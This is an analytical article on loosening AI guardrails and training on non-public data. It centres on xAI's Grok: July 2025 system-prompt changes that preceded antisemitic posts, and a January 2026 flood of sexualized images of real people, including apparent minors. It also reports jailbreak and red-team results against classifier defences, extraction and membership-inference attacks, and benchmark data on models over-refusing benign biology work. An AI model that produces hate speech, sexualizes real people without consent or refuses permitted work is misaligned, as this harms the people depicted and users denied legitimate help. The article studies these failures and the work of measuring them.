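# Safety and privacy concerns about loosened AI guardrails and training on non-public data

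## What is being loosened and what critics fear

An AI guardrail is any measure that limits what a model will produce. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta train their models to refuse certain requests, screen inputs and outputs, and set rules for their customers. They can relax these measures too. They also choose what their models learn from, which now includes non-public data, meaning data that is not openly published, such as private chats, company files, records of staff activity, health records or classified documents. Critics say that developers cause harm both by loosening guardrails and by training on non-public data.

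Many of the cases in this dispute come from xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, announced on February 2, 2026 that it had bought xAI (O'Brien, Associated Press, 2026). The unit became SpaceXAI in July, according to Gizmodo (2026), and in October Musk said he would rename it SpaceXSI (Reuters, *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI*, 2026).

### From raw data to a released model

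Developers build a model in stages and can tighten or loosen restrictions at nearly every stage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026) describes most of these stages.

Teams first constrain a model by filtering its training data. They collect an immense number of examples from across the internet, remove duplicates and exclude material they do not want the model to learn from. Some data matters far more than the rest. A model trained on virology papers may give better help with dangerous biology, and an image generator trained on pictures of nude people is easier to misuse for fake intimate images of real people. But strict filtering is expensive at this scale, filters make mistakes, and whether a page is harmful often depends on who reads it and why.

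Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast body of text or images. The model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. Training on text usually involves having the model predict the next piece of a passage, then adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the error. This continues for weeks or months, over billions or trillions of examples. Because nobody writes the resulting knowledge in by hand, a single fact can't be found in the weights and cleanly deleted. Researchers are working on "unlearning", further training meant to suppress a chosen area of knowledge, but Bengio and colleagues report that it has so far proved hard to do robustly. For practical purposes, developers can't remove what a model has learned from data that got past the filter.

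Most of a model's refusals come from fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of data. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer they rated highly. Rewarding refusals to give bomb-making instructions makes such refusals more likely, while asking raters to prefer bold answers makes refusals rarer. Developers also collect jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into complying, and train the model to resist them. A company can loosen a model by doing less of this safety training.

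Next, the developer turns the model into a product and adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed ahead of every conversation, usually out of the user's sight. The developer might use it to instruct the model to avoid a topic or answer bluntly. The system prompt is the easiest constraint to change, since an employee can edit a paragraph and a chatbot with millions of users can behave differently the same day.

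Input and output filters are separate programs that check the user's request before it reaches the model and the model's answer before it reaches the user. Bengio and colleagues rate them as very effective against accidental harm and misuse, although they need extra computing power and some attacks get past them. A developer can loosen a filter by raising its threshold for blocking or by switching it off for one product.

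Usage rules apply to people rather than software. The consumer SpaceXSI *Terms of Service* (2026), for example, require individual users to follow an acceptable use policy, while separate terms cover businesses and developers. Such rules are only as strong as the monitoring behind them. A developer that watches for misuse can close an offender's account, but if it stops watching, it has loosened the rules even though their wording is the same.

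The last decision is how to release the model. The developer can keep it behind a chat app, let other companies' software send it requests, or publish its numerical parameters, known as open weights, so that anyone can run and alter it. Open release undoes much of the earlier safety work, because the developer's system prompt, filters and account closures do not apply to someone running a private copy, and that person can fine-tune the model to stop refusing requests. The developer also cannot recall the weights. Careful filtering of the training data is a more durable safeguard, because it is harder to misuse a model for something it never learned.

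Outsiders seldom know which of these constraints a company has changed, because developers publish little about how they build and safeguard their most advanced models. This makes it hard to assign blame when a chatbot starts to produce worse material. The cause may be an edited prompt, a weaker filter or new training data, and each needs a different fix.

### Whose data, and what kind

AI developers have almost exhausted the freely accessible data on the internet, according to InternetUA's *Маск хоче навчати Grok на думках працівників SpaceX* (2026). Much of the rest is behind a login, and grouping it by the people it concerns is helpful.

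The most familiar kind of non-public data comes from users, who type questions, upload photographs and confide in chatbots. Users also post on social networks, and xAI gained direct control of a continuous stream of posts when it bought the network X in March 2025. *xAI* (Zou, 2026) describes this as an advantage that other developers lack. Most of those posts are public, unlike users' private conversations with Grok.

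Employees produce emails, code and documents, and leave traces of how they work. Musk told SpaceX staff in August 2026 that Grok would train on internal company data, including their own contributions, according to Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk Tells SpaceX Staff Grok Will Be Trained On Their Work* (2026). Meta had recorded its employees' keystrokes and mouse movements until it paused the project in June.

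Business customers share contracts, source code and client records with AI providers when their staff use a model at work. Some insist on zero data retention, a provider's promise not to store a customer's inputs and outputs after answering. If the provider keeps that promise, it can't train on that data later.

Medical notes, scans and test results contain information about patients, and Bengio and colleagues mention a large collection of radiological images as a typical dataset for fine-tuning. Governments hold classified files, as well as tax, benefit and police records about ordinary citizens.

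Arguments about this data often confuse three properties, though data can have one without another. Data is proprietary if somebody has the right to control its use, personal if it relates to an identifiable human being, and secret if its holder keeps it from others. A novel on sale in a bookshop is proprietary but neither personal nor secret. A post on X under the writer's own name is personal even though anyone can read it, which is why Ireland's data protection regulator could open an inquiry in April 2025 into whether training Grok on Europeans' public posts was lawful. A classified satellite photograph of an empty airfield is secret but not personal.

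These differences matter most when data is sold. *SpaceX weighs buying data from troubled startups to train its AI models* (Constantin, 2026) reports that SpaceX has held informal talks about buying customer and operational records from failed startups. The precedent is Google's $10 million offer for the records of the collapsed airline Spirit, which include 100 million emails and 500 million Teams workplace chat messages. A sale can transfer the airline's ownership of those records, but not the consent of the people who wrote the messages or appear in them, and confidential messages remain confidential after the sale. Owning the data therefore doesn't resolve critics' concerns, which are usually about privacy or secrecy.

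### The two causal claims

Critics mainly argue that looser guardrails lead to more harmful output, and that training on non-public data either exposes that data or makes the model more dangerous.

Niusha Shafiabady, a computer scientist at Australian Catholic University, claims in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *When Guardrails Collapse* that Musk pushed his team to loosen Grok's safety controls to make it more engaging, that staff warned the system was not ready, and that sexualized images followed, some of them involving minors. Outlook India's *'Weak Safeguards Were A Feature'* (2026) reports that Virginia and Oregon make a similar allegation about weak safeguards in lawsuits against Musk's companies. Shafiabady relies on press reports, and the states have so far only made allegations. Even if every detail is right, we could not infer from the order of events how much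 of the harm the loosening caused.

Guardrails can fail even when developers try hard to prevent it. One project gathered more than 60,000 attacks that got leading models to break their own companies' rules. The effect of loosening guardrails therefore depends on how much less effort a harmful request takes and how many more people make one. Company safety plans do not always help in estimating this, because they concentrate on a few kinds of risk. Bengio and colleagues observe that the plans put less emphasis on non-consensual intimate imagery.

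The claim about exposure starts from memorization, in which a model retains particular training examples closely enough to reproduce or reveal them. Suppose a company trains a model on its support logs, and one log contains a woman's home address. If the model has memorized that log, a stranger who types its opening words may get back the rest, including the address. Getting a model to output memorized text is called extraction. A subtler attack is membership inference, working out from a model's behavior whether a given record was in its training data. This can do harm even if the model outputs none of the record. If a clinic trained a model only on the files of its HIV patients, anyone who can show that a certain man's file was among them has learned his diagnosis.

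The best-known technical answer is differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one record can change the trained model. If the model comes out nearly the same with or without the woman's support log, nobody can learn much about her in particular from it. But data can also be exposed before a model is trained. Staff at Cursor, a coding startup SpaceX was then acquiring, looked into whether confidential data had reached SpaceX for AI training, according to The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training*.

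The claim that such training makes a model more dangerous does not depend on any single record leaking. A model trained on thousands of classified weapons reports might help a stranger design a weapon without repeating a sentence from any of them. Differential privacy would do little to prevent this, because it limits the influence of each report, while the skill comes from all of them together. Evidence that a model rarely repeats its training data therefore does not show that the data was safe to train on. Conversely, a model can leak addresses without being able to help anyone design a weapon.

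The two claims also overlap in practice, because relaxing a guardrail can expose private training data. An output filter that catches home addresses hides any the model has memorized, but they stay in the weights. If the developer later relaxes the filter, the model may reveal them.

### The replies, and the idea of marginal risk

Those who favor looser limits point to over-refusal, where a model refuses a harmless request. For example, a nurse asks what dose of a painkiller is fatal and gets a lecture instead of an answer. Defenders of open weights say openness spreads the benefits of AI to people who could never afford to train a model, and lets them keep sensitive data on their own machines. Developers under commercial pressure argue that a company that holds back will lose its customers to one that doesn't, so its restraint protects nobody.

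All three replies rely to some extent on marginal risk, the harm a model adds beyond what existing tools and information allow. Suppose a public library buys a book on picking locks. The book could help a burglar, but if free videos teach the same lesson, the library has added almost nothing to the number of burglaries. If it instead lent out a master key that opened every house in town, it would have added a great deal. How alarming the book is does not by itself show how much harm the library adds by lending it.

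Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, built a framework for applying this test to openly released models. They found that the marginal risk was low in some cases, but that there was too little research to establish it for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing tools. Evidence that a model produced something harmful, which critics cite, does not show that the model added harm, and developers who respond that the same material was available elsewhere have usually not checked how easily people could get it.

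The test can also mislead when developers apply it one release at a time. If each of ten models adds 5 percent to the previous level of risk, each increase looks tolerable, but the total rises by about 63 percent. Bengio and colleagues warn of this kind of accumulation. Anyone who uses marginal risk as a defense has to say what the baseline is and whether earlier releases have already raised it.

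Comparing what a model reveals with what is already public tends to favor the critics when the data is private. A stranger's conversation with a chatbot usually isn't available anywhere else, so a model that reveals it causes nearly all of the harm, unless an earlier breach had already leaked the text.

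## How content guardrails work and what loosening them changes

Developers usually combine several guardrails, such as refusal training, system prompts and filters. These catch different things, so the effect of loosening depends on which ones the developer loosens.

### What each layer catches and misses

Refusal training works best on openly malicious requests and much less well on ambiguous ones, because the model has learned to react to what the user seems to intend. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) showed this in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* by asking o3, an OpenAI model trained this way, for the same technical details about igniting fireworks material in two wordings. It refused the one that sounded slightly more sinister and answered the other in full.

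In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested such training against thousands of attempts to trick the company's Claude 3.5 Sonnet model into helping with chemical weapons. With refusal training as its only protection, the model blocked 14% of them. The test was deliberately hard, since the team kept only attempts that worked on a model with no safety training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet would refuse far more of the crude requests that most people type.

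The system prompt lets a developer deal with problems that nobody foresaw during training, and it takes precedence over what the user types. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) reports that Anthropic has used it to tighten Claude's rules on fiction. Within months, the company replaced an instruction that permitted some sexual and violent themes with one that prohibited graphic content. But a system prompt is only more text for the model to take into account, so the model can fail to follow it.

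Filters are harder to bypass because they do not rely on the main model to refuse. Sharma and colleagues wrote a list of permitted and forbidden topics, generated examples of each, and trained two smaller models on them. One checks the user's request, and the other checks the answer as the main model writes it and can stop it partway. The system blocked more than 95% of attempts to bypass it, but Claude also refused an additional 0.38% of ordinary conversations and needed 23.7% more computing power to run.

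An earlier version of these filters was too strict. Anthropic offered outsiders up to $15,000 to defeat it, and in an estimated 3,000-plus hours of attempts, nobody found a technique that worked on all ten test questions. But it also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website, which made it useless as a product.

Most of the progress since then has been in reducing the computing power that guardrails need. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a very simple detector monitors Claude's internal calculations. Claude performs these anyway, so monitoring them takes almost no extra computing power. The detector sends about 5.5% of conversations to a larger filter, which reads the request and the answer together. When Anthropic ran the system silently on a month of real traffic, it flagged 0.05% of requests and used about a fortieth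 of the computing power of a large filter that reads everything. Testers made about 198,000 attempts to beat it and found one serious weakness, but no technique that worked on all eight test questions.

The drop in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% overstates the benefit of the new design. Cunningham and colleagues also measured a version of the older two-filter system for comparison, and it refused only 0.073% of traffic, so different thresholds and training rules probably explain most of the improvement.

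Anthropic built these filters to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so they would not stop a racist joke. A developer who wants to block such jokes needs another filter or has to rely on the model's training and the system prompt.

Some developers also offer modes that loosen the limits only for users who choose them. xAI has given Grok an "Unhinged" personality for crude conversation and a "Spicy" setting for racier images and video. Grok's personalities depend heavily on prompts. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* describes several personalities, including a romantic companion, a therapist and a conspiracy theorist instructed to convince users that a secret global cabal controls the world.

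Unlike loosening the default, an optional mode spares people who don't want such material. But it doesn't protect third parties, because a user who turns on a sexual image mode can't consent on behalf of a real person in the picture. The lack of consent from the people depicted was central to the complaints about Grok's sexualized images in January 2026.

### The price of a stricter filter

Suppose that a chatbot receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. The developer can choose between a strict filter and a looser one.

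| | Strict filter | Looser filter |
|---|---|---|
| Share of harmful requests caught | 95% | 80% |
| Share of harmless requests blocked | 1% | 0.1% |
| Harmful requests let through | 50 | 200 |
| Harmless requests blocked | 9,990 | 999 |
| Share of blocked requests that were harmful | 8.7% | 44.5% |

More than nine in ten of the requests the strict filter blocks are harmless, even though it blocks only 1% of all harmless requests. There are 999 harmless requests for every harmful one, so the filter blocks far more harmless requests than harmful ones.

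Switching to the looser filter allows 8,991 more harmless requests and 150 more harmful ones, a ratio of about 60 to 1. Whether this is a good trade depends on what the harmful requests are for. It makes little sense to refuse 60 innocent users to stop one crude joke, but refusing 60 biology students is justified if it stops one request that could help somebody release a pathogen. A developer can therefore have good reason to loosen its limits on one subject while tightening them on another, so a company that announces "fewer restrictions" tells the public very little unless it names the subjects.

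The rate also depends on how common harmful requests are. If 10,000 of the million were harmful, the same switch would let through 8,910 more harmless requests and 1,500 more harmful ones, or about six harmless requests for each harmful one. So a setting that is sensible for an office assistant could be reckless for an anonymous image generator that attracts people who want to humiliate somebody.

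People can also retry after being blocked. If each attempt had an independent chance of success, someone who tried three times would get past the strict filter at least once about 14% of the time, and past the looser one about 49% of the time. In practice the attempts are not independent, since a filter that misses a request once will tend to miss it again. But repeated attempts still raise the chance of success, so a developer that loosens its filters should also watch for users who keep getting blocked.

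This trade-off isn't fixed, because a better filter can reduce both kinds of error at once. At the rates Anthropic reported, its 2025 system would add 3,800 refusals per million requests, and its 2026 system would add 500. It also helps to do something other than block a flagged request. Many false alarms are acceptable from the first detector in the 2026 system because an alarm leads only to a second check. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes a filter with open weights, suggests sending uncertain cases to a stronger filter or a human reviewer.

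### Grok's instructions in July 2025

The best-known example of loosening through a system prompt comes from xAI, which had already had trouble with Grok's instructions twice in 2025. In February an engineer told Grok to censor posts that accused Musk of spreading misinformation, according to *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*. In May an employee added material about "white genocide" in South Africa to those instructions, and Grok then raised the subject with users. In response, xAI promised to publish its system prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code.

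Outsiders could therefore see that xAI had changed the instructions over the July 4 weekend. The new version told Grok to assume that media viewpoints were biased (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*). It also told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*), as long as those claims were well substantiated.

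On July 8 Grok posted antisemitic remarks on X, praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI began removing the posts and announced that it had acted "to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X", according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025). This suggests that xAI either had no output filter for hate speech on Grok's public replies or had one that failed. On July 9 xAI deleted the line about politically incorrect claims. Neumann and colleagues document that it had added a similar line by July 12.

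According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI attributed the posts to a code update late on July 7 that accidentally gave Grok a set of obsolete instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. Many people had assumed that the deleted line was the cause. xAI ran experiments to find which of the obsolete instructions were responsible and blamed three in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces. Grok was told not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. xAI concluded that together these instructions led Grok to put engagement ahead of its values and to reinforce hate speech already present in a thread.

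If this is right, two of the three lines were instructions about style, and someone checking the prompt for dangerous permissions could easily have overlooked them. A company can unintentionally loosen a guardrail by asking for a chattier product.

The episode shows how quickly a prompt can change a model's public behavior without retraining. A later test by the *New York Times* gives better evidence that prompts cause such changes. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, reporters asked Grok 41 political questions under the different system prompts that xAI had used over time. By the July 11 version, more than half of the answers had moved to the right. About a third had moved to the left, according to the *Times* passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). A business version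 of Grok without these instructions gave more neutral answers, so a few sentences in a prompt can change a model's answers substantially, though not always in the direction the writer wants.

Outsiders can't tell from the July posts how much each line contributed. xAI changed Grok's public instructions and then accidentally restored old ones within a few days, and there is only the company's word for what its experiments found. The same lines might not have had this effect on another company's model, because a prompt can only bring out behavior that training has made possible. Musk blamed the training. He wrote that he had spent hours trying to fix the problem with the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", according to Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*. Czopek also thinks that Grok's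 training and the material it draws on probably played a part.

It is also hard to say how common such posts were. For *@GrokSet*, Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) collected more than a million posts from conversations involving Grok between March and October 2025. An automatic classifier flagged 366 of Grok's replies, or 0.09%, mostly for obscenity and casual rudeness. It found no attacks on people's identity, although the period includes July 8. The worst posts were probably missing from the collection because xAI had been deleting them, and Migliarini and colleagues call their figure a lower bound. Their reading of the flagged replies supports one part of xAI's account, that Grok sometimes picked up a hostile tone from the user it was answering.

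Publishing prompts has not made every change visible. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) reports that in October 2025, tests of Grok 4's website gave a piece of ethnonationalist pseudo-science scores from 10 to 92, with higher scores meaning stronger endorsement. Two weeks later, the scores were all between 70 and 75. The average for the version for software developers stayed at 24.8 over the same period. xAI documented no change to the model. The most likely explanation is a new system prompt on the website, but only xAI could confirm this.

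### The case for looser limits

People who want looser limits consider the strict filter's blocking of 9,990 harmless requests a serious harm in itself. A refusal can leave a patient without an answer or a researcher without a tool, and companies have less reason to count these failures than the ones that attract news coverage.

Researchers began testing for over-refusal with *XSTest* (2023), a small set of handwritten prompts that sound dangerous but are safe, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. The set has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones, according to *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025). Without the unsafe prompts, a model that answered everything would get a perfect score. A larger test, OR-Bench, also pairs its harmless prompts with 600 toxic ones.

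*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that recent models have nearly mastered these tests. Newer tests are harder. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) introduced one with 580 single prompts and another with longer conversations, in which the model has to use the context to recognize that a request is harmless.

But a model can score well on general tests and still over-refuse severely in a particular field. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested models on biology research prompts. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused 97.2% of them, including 91.7% of attempts at prompts the researchers had classed as benign. Mistral Large 3, DeepSeek R1 and Amazon Nova Pro refused almost none, though framing the same prompts differently raised Nova Pro's refusal rate from 0.6% to 86.7%. The benign group contained only 12 prompts, each tried five times, so the exact percentages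 deserve little weight, but the gap between companies is far too large to be an accident of sampling.

*BioFirewall* (2026) found a milder version of the problem when it asked models to screen biological sequences for danger. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to screen 83% of the toxins and 38% of the harmless sequences. Claude Haiku 4.5, from the same company, refused none of the toxins and almost none of the harmless sequences. The 0.05% refusal rate for Anthropic's filters is irrelevant to a biologist using Sonnet 5 for this work, because it averages everyone's traffic and the false alarms fall mainly on people in a few professions. Low refusal rates also carry a risk, since a model that never refuses will help the rare person who shouldn't get help.

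OpenAI has tried to escape this choice with what it calls safe completions. Yuan and colleagues trained models to judge whether their answer would be safe, instead of whether the user meant well. A model can then answer fully, give only general information, or decline and suggest an alternative. During training, each answer gets a score for safety, *s*, and one for helpfulness, *h*, both between 0 and 1, and the model's reward is

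*r* = *h* × *s*.

Suppose someone asks how car thieves work. A detailed manual might score 1 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal is safe but almost useless, so it might get a reward of 0.1. A general account of common methods, with advice on protecting a car, might score 0.7 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.7. Training therefore pushes the model toward the most useful answer that stays within the rules.

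To test this, Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise similar models, one with safe completions and one with ordinary refusals. Human reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87% for the refusal model. In direct comparisons, they found the safe-completion model more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal model more helpful 30% of the time, with the rest tied. However, the safe-completion model did slightly worse on openly malicious requests.

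OpenAI also compared GPT-5, which uses safe completions, with the older o3. Of GPT-5's unsafe answers about dangerous biology, 14.7% were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. This comparison is weaker evidence because the two models differ in many other ways, but the controlled experiment suggests that some over-refusal comes from crude methods and that developers can remove it with little loss of safety. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of research with the same aim.

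The free-speech argument for looser limits would hold even if filters never made a mistake. An adult can read an extremist's manifesto in a library to understand it, rebut it or even agree with it. If a chatbot refuses to discuss the manifesto, a private company has decided which ideas its users may examine, usually without explanation or appeal. The few companies that run the leading chatbots can make that decision for a great many people. Anyone who writes a rule against "offensive" opinions must take a side on what is offensive, and the rule is most likely to restrict people with unpopular opinions.

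OpenAI accepted much of this in February 2025, when it revised its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) supports "intellectual freedom" and states that "no idea is inherently off limits for discussion", as long as the model isn't causing significant harm. OpenAI's models should still never give detailed instructions for building a bomb or violate someone's privacy.

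The US government adopted a more partisan version in July 2025, when President Donald Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It directs federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and it singles out diversity, equity and inclusion as a threat to accuracy. The order applies only to government purchases, so companies can still sell other models to the public. But a company that wants federal contracts may find it simplest to change its model for everyone.

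The free-speech argument is strong for opinions and ideas but much weaker for working weapon instructions or a fake nude picture of a real woman, where the objection has nothing to do with the user's views. It also supports removing instructions to the model more than replacing them. When xAI told Grok to distrust the media, users exchanged one company's editorial line for another's, and in the *Times* test Grok was more neutral without one. The executive order has a similar weakness, because it gives officials a say in what counts as neutral, which gives vendors a reason to avoid answers that would annoy those officials.

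### xAI's written limits

Companies can make a loosening easier to judge by stating their limits in advance and publishing test results. Leading developers usually release a safety report, known as a system card, with each major model. In *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, Nolan (2025) reports that xAI released Grok 4 without one, within days of the antisemitic posts. The company had signed commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul to be open about its models' capabilities and its risk assessments. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said it had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. Samuel Marks, a researcher at its competitor Anthropic, called the lack of reporting "reckless". Nolan notes that Google and OpenAI had also released models before their reports were ready.

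About a month later, xAI (2025) issued a *Risk Management Framework* dated August 20. It describes the familiar layers of safety training, system prompts, and filters on inputs and outputs. The filters are for questions about weapons of mass destruction and cyberterrorism, although elsewhere xAI writes that it relies on its basic refusal policy to prevent cyberattacks. It likewise trains and instructs Grok to decline requests that show a clear intent to commit other serious crimes.

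The framework sets two numerical conditions for releasing a model. The first is that it must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, which matches the 95% catch rate of the strict filter in the example. xAI's test also includes harmless questions, but the framework doesn't limit how many of those a model may refuse. The second condition is a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers under pressure with its answers when asked neutrally. The conditions cover only weapons-related questions and honesty, so a model could meet both and still post what Grok posted on July 8.

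In December xAI (2025) revised the document to comply with a new California law and renamed it the *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework*. The revision broadened the definition of a catastrophe from more than 100 deaths to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, and left both numerical conditions unchanged. The framework states that the benefits of releasing a model may sometimes outweigh a risk found in testing. It also applies the marginal-risk argument by permitting Grok to answer some otherwise restricted questions if the information is easy to find.

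These documents are more specific than a promise to be careful, so outsiders can hold xAI to them. But they set thresholds without reporting the models' results. xAI states that its models "do not exhibit high levels of concerning propensities" in real-world settings but gives no figures to support this. Both versions also treat the public's use of Grok on X as a way to discover risks and respond to them quickly. In July 2025, xAI credited X users with helping it identify the problem after they had already read the posts.

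## The Grok image episode of January 2026

Six months after its antisemitic posts, Grok posted large numbers of sexualized pictures of real people on X. This is the best-measured case of a company releasing a weakly guarded feature to a mass audience, because the pictures were public and three outside groups analyzed them.

### From launch to restrictions

xAI introduced Grok's "Spicy" mode in August 2025. By December, users on X were increasingly asking Grok's public account there to undress people in photographs, according to AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from a European nonprofit. Around Christmas, Musk promoted a new editing button that made such requests easier. PetaPixel's *X Users Have the Power to Edit Any Image Without Permission* (2025) reports that any user could alter any picture on X by typing the change they wanted. They didn't need permission,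 and X did not notify the person whose picture it was.

On December 28, 2025, Grok posted an apology for a sexualized image of two girls who looked between 12 and 16. The apology was generated text, so it does not show what xAI's managers knew. Interest rose sharply on December 31, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Users then sent the account large numbers of requests to undress women and children in photographs or pose them sexually. On January 3 Musk wrote that anyone using Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it.

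X limited Grok's image tool to paying users on January 8, or January 9 by some accounts. On January 14 it announced that Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Holyrood, a Scottish political magazine, notes that this applied to paying users too. Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok by then, and the Philippines followed. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, and California's attorney general opened investigations that week.

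### Three measurements

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, took a random sample of 20,000 images from the 4.6 million that Grok produced on X in 11 days. It used software to identify the sexualized images in the sample and scaled up the result to all 4.6 million. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the CCDH's figures.

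In the *New York Times* article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) took their total from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X. They ran two AI models on 525,000 of the images, one to find women and the other to judge whether the image was sexual, and checked a selection by hand.

In *Grok Unleashed*, a study for AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) collected 20,000 images that Grok had made for about 8,500 users. A Google Gemini model recorded the apparent age and sex of each person shown and whether they wore minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini.

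| | Period covered | What the study counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCDH | December 29 to January 8 | Photorealistic people of any age or sex in sexual positions, underwear, swimwear or similar clothing, or images with sexual fluids | 65%, or about 3 million images |
| Conger and colleagues | December 31 to January 8 | Sexualized images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million images |
| Bouchaud | December 25 to January 1 | Images with people in minimal attire | 53% of the sample |

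The percentages differ partly because the studies counted different things. Bouchaud found that 81% of the people in minimal attire appeared to be women. If the same proportion held in CCDH's sample, sexualized images of women would make up about 53% of all images. The rest of the gap between CCDH and the *Times* probably comes from their definitions, since the *Times* called its estimate conservative and CCDH counted ordinary swimwear. TechSpot reports an even higher figure, 85%, from another researcher, Genevieve Oh.

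The *Times* and CCDH found similar volumes of images over almost the same period, and even the *Times*'s cautious estimate implies about 200,000 sexualized images of women a day. The second estimate is useful because readers may wonder whether CCDH is impartial. Musk sued CCDH in 2023 over its research on hate speech on X, and a judge dismissed the case.

The *Times* also found that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before December 31 and more than 4.4 million in the nine days that followed, a fourteenfold increase. Musk had promoted the editing button several days before the jump, so its launch alone does not explain the increase. CCDH's count starts two days earlier than the *Times* count but is only about 200,000 images higher. If the two totals are comparable, most of the growth came after Musk's posts on December 31. The weak guardrail made the images possible, and Musk's publicity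 probably helped bring in the users who requested them.

### How precise the estimates are

CCDH's sample is large enough to measure a common kind of image precisely. If a random sample of *n* images contains a share *p* of some kind, the standard error of that share is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

CCDH classed 12,995 of its 20,000 sampled images as sexualized, or 65%, with a standard error of 0.34 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval is 64.3% to 65.6%, which corresponds to between 2.97 million and 3.03 million of all 4.6 million images.

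The estimate for children is much less certain because it is based on only 101 images, or 0.505% of the sample, with a standard error of 0.05 percentage points. CCDH published a total of 23,338, but the true total could be from about 18,800 to 27,900. Even 18,800 would mean an average of one sexualized image of an apparent child every 51 seconds.

These ranges account only for random sampling error, not for images that CCDH misclassified. CCDH reported an F1 score of 95% for its software, which combines precision (the share of flagged images that are sexualized) and recall (the share of sexualized images that the software flags). An F1 score of about 95% could result from 92% precision and 98% recall, which would make the true share of sexualized images 61%, or from 98% precision and 92% recall, which would make it 69%. Classification errors could therefore move the headline figure by about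 four points in either direction, roughly six times as much as sampling error.

Misclassification matters even more for rare images. If the software wrongly flagged one image in 200 as a sexualized child, it would produce 100 false cases in a sample of 20,000, about as many as CCDH found. Somebody therefore has to check the flagged images. A CCDH spokesperson described the sample as "manually reviewed" in South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images*. Manual review should catch most obvious errors, but a reviewer cannot reliably tell a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old in a generated picture.

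Bouchaud's results show how much depends on these judgments. Gemini estimated that 2% of the images, or about 400, depicted someone aged 18 or younger. Bouchaud examined those images by hand and found that 30 showed young women or girls in minimal attire. This is less than a third of CCDH's count from a sample of the same size, and chance alone would almost never produce that gap. CCDH used a broader definition of sexualized images, and most of its sample probably came from after December 31, when the requests may have become worse.

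Bouchaud also checked 100 images by hand and found proportions that matched Gemini's. A check of this size can confirm a figure of 53% only to within about ten percentage points. The *Times* analyzed so many images that sampling error is negligible, but its reporters applied a rate from the first week of January to the whole nine days. They also do not explain how they chose the 525,000 images.

### What the counts leave out

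None of the studies measured how many people had consented. CCDH did not examine the prompts, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, so its total combines altered photographs of real people with pictures of people who don't exist. It also includes pictures that people requested of themselves, as Musk did. Some of the original photographs may already have shown people in swimwear. The evidence therefore doesn't support calling all 3 million images non-consensual, as some commentary has.

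There is good indirect evidence that many were. Bouchaud examined 50,000 posts mentioning Grok and found that about 95% were replies. In 97.5% of those replies, the person mentioning Grok had not written the original post. This figure covers all requests, including plain questions, and about a quarter or more of the posts asked for images. But the words "her", "put", "remove" and "bikini" were prominent in the image requests. Public figures appeared in only 6% of the images, so most of the people depicted were probably ordinary users or minor influencers.

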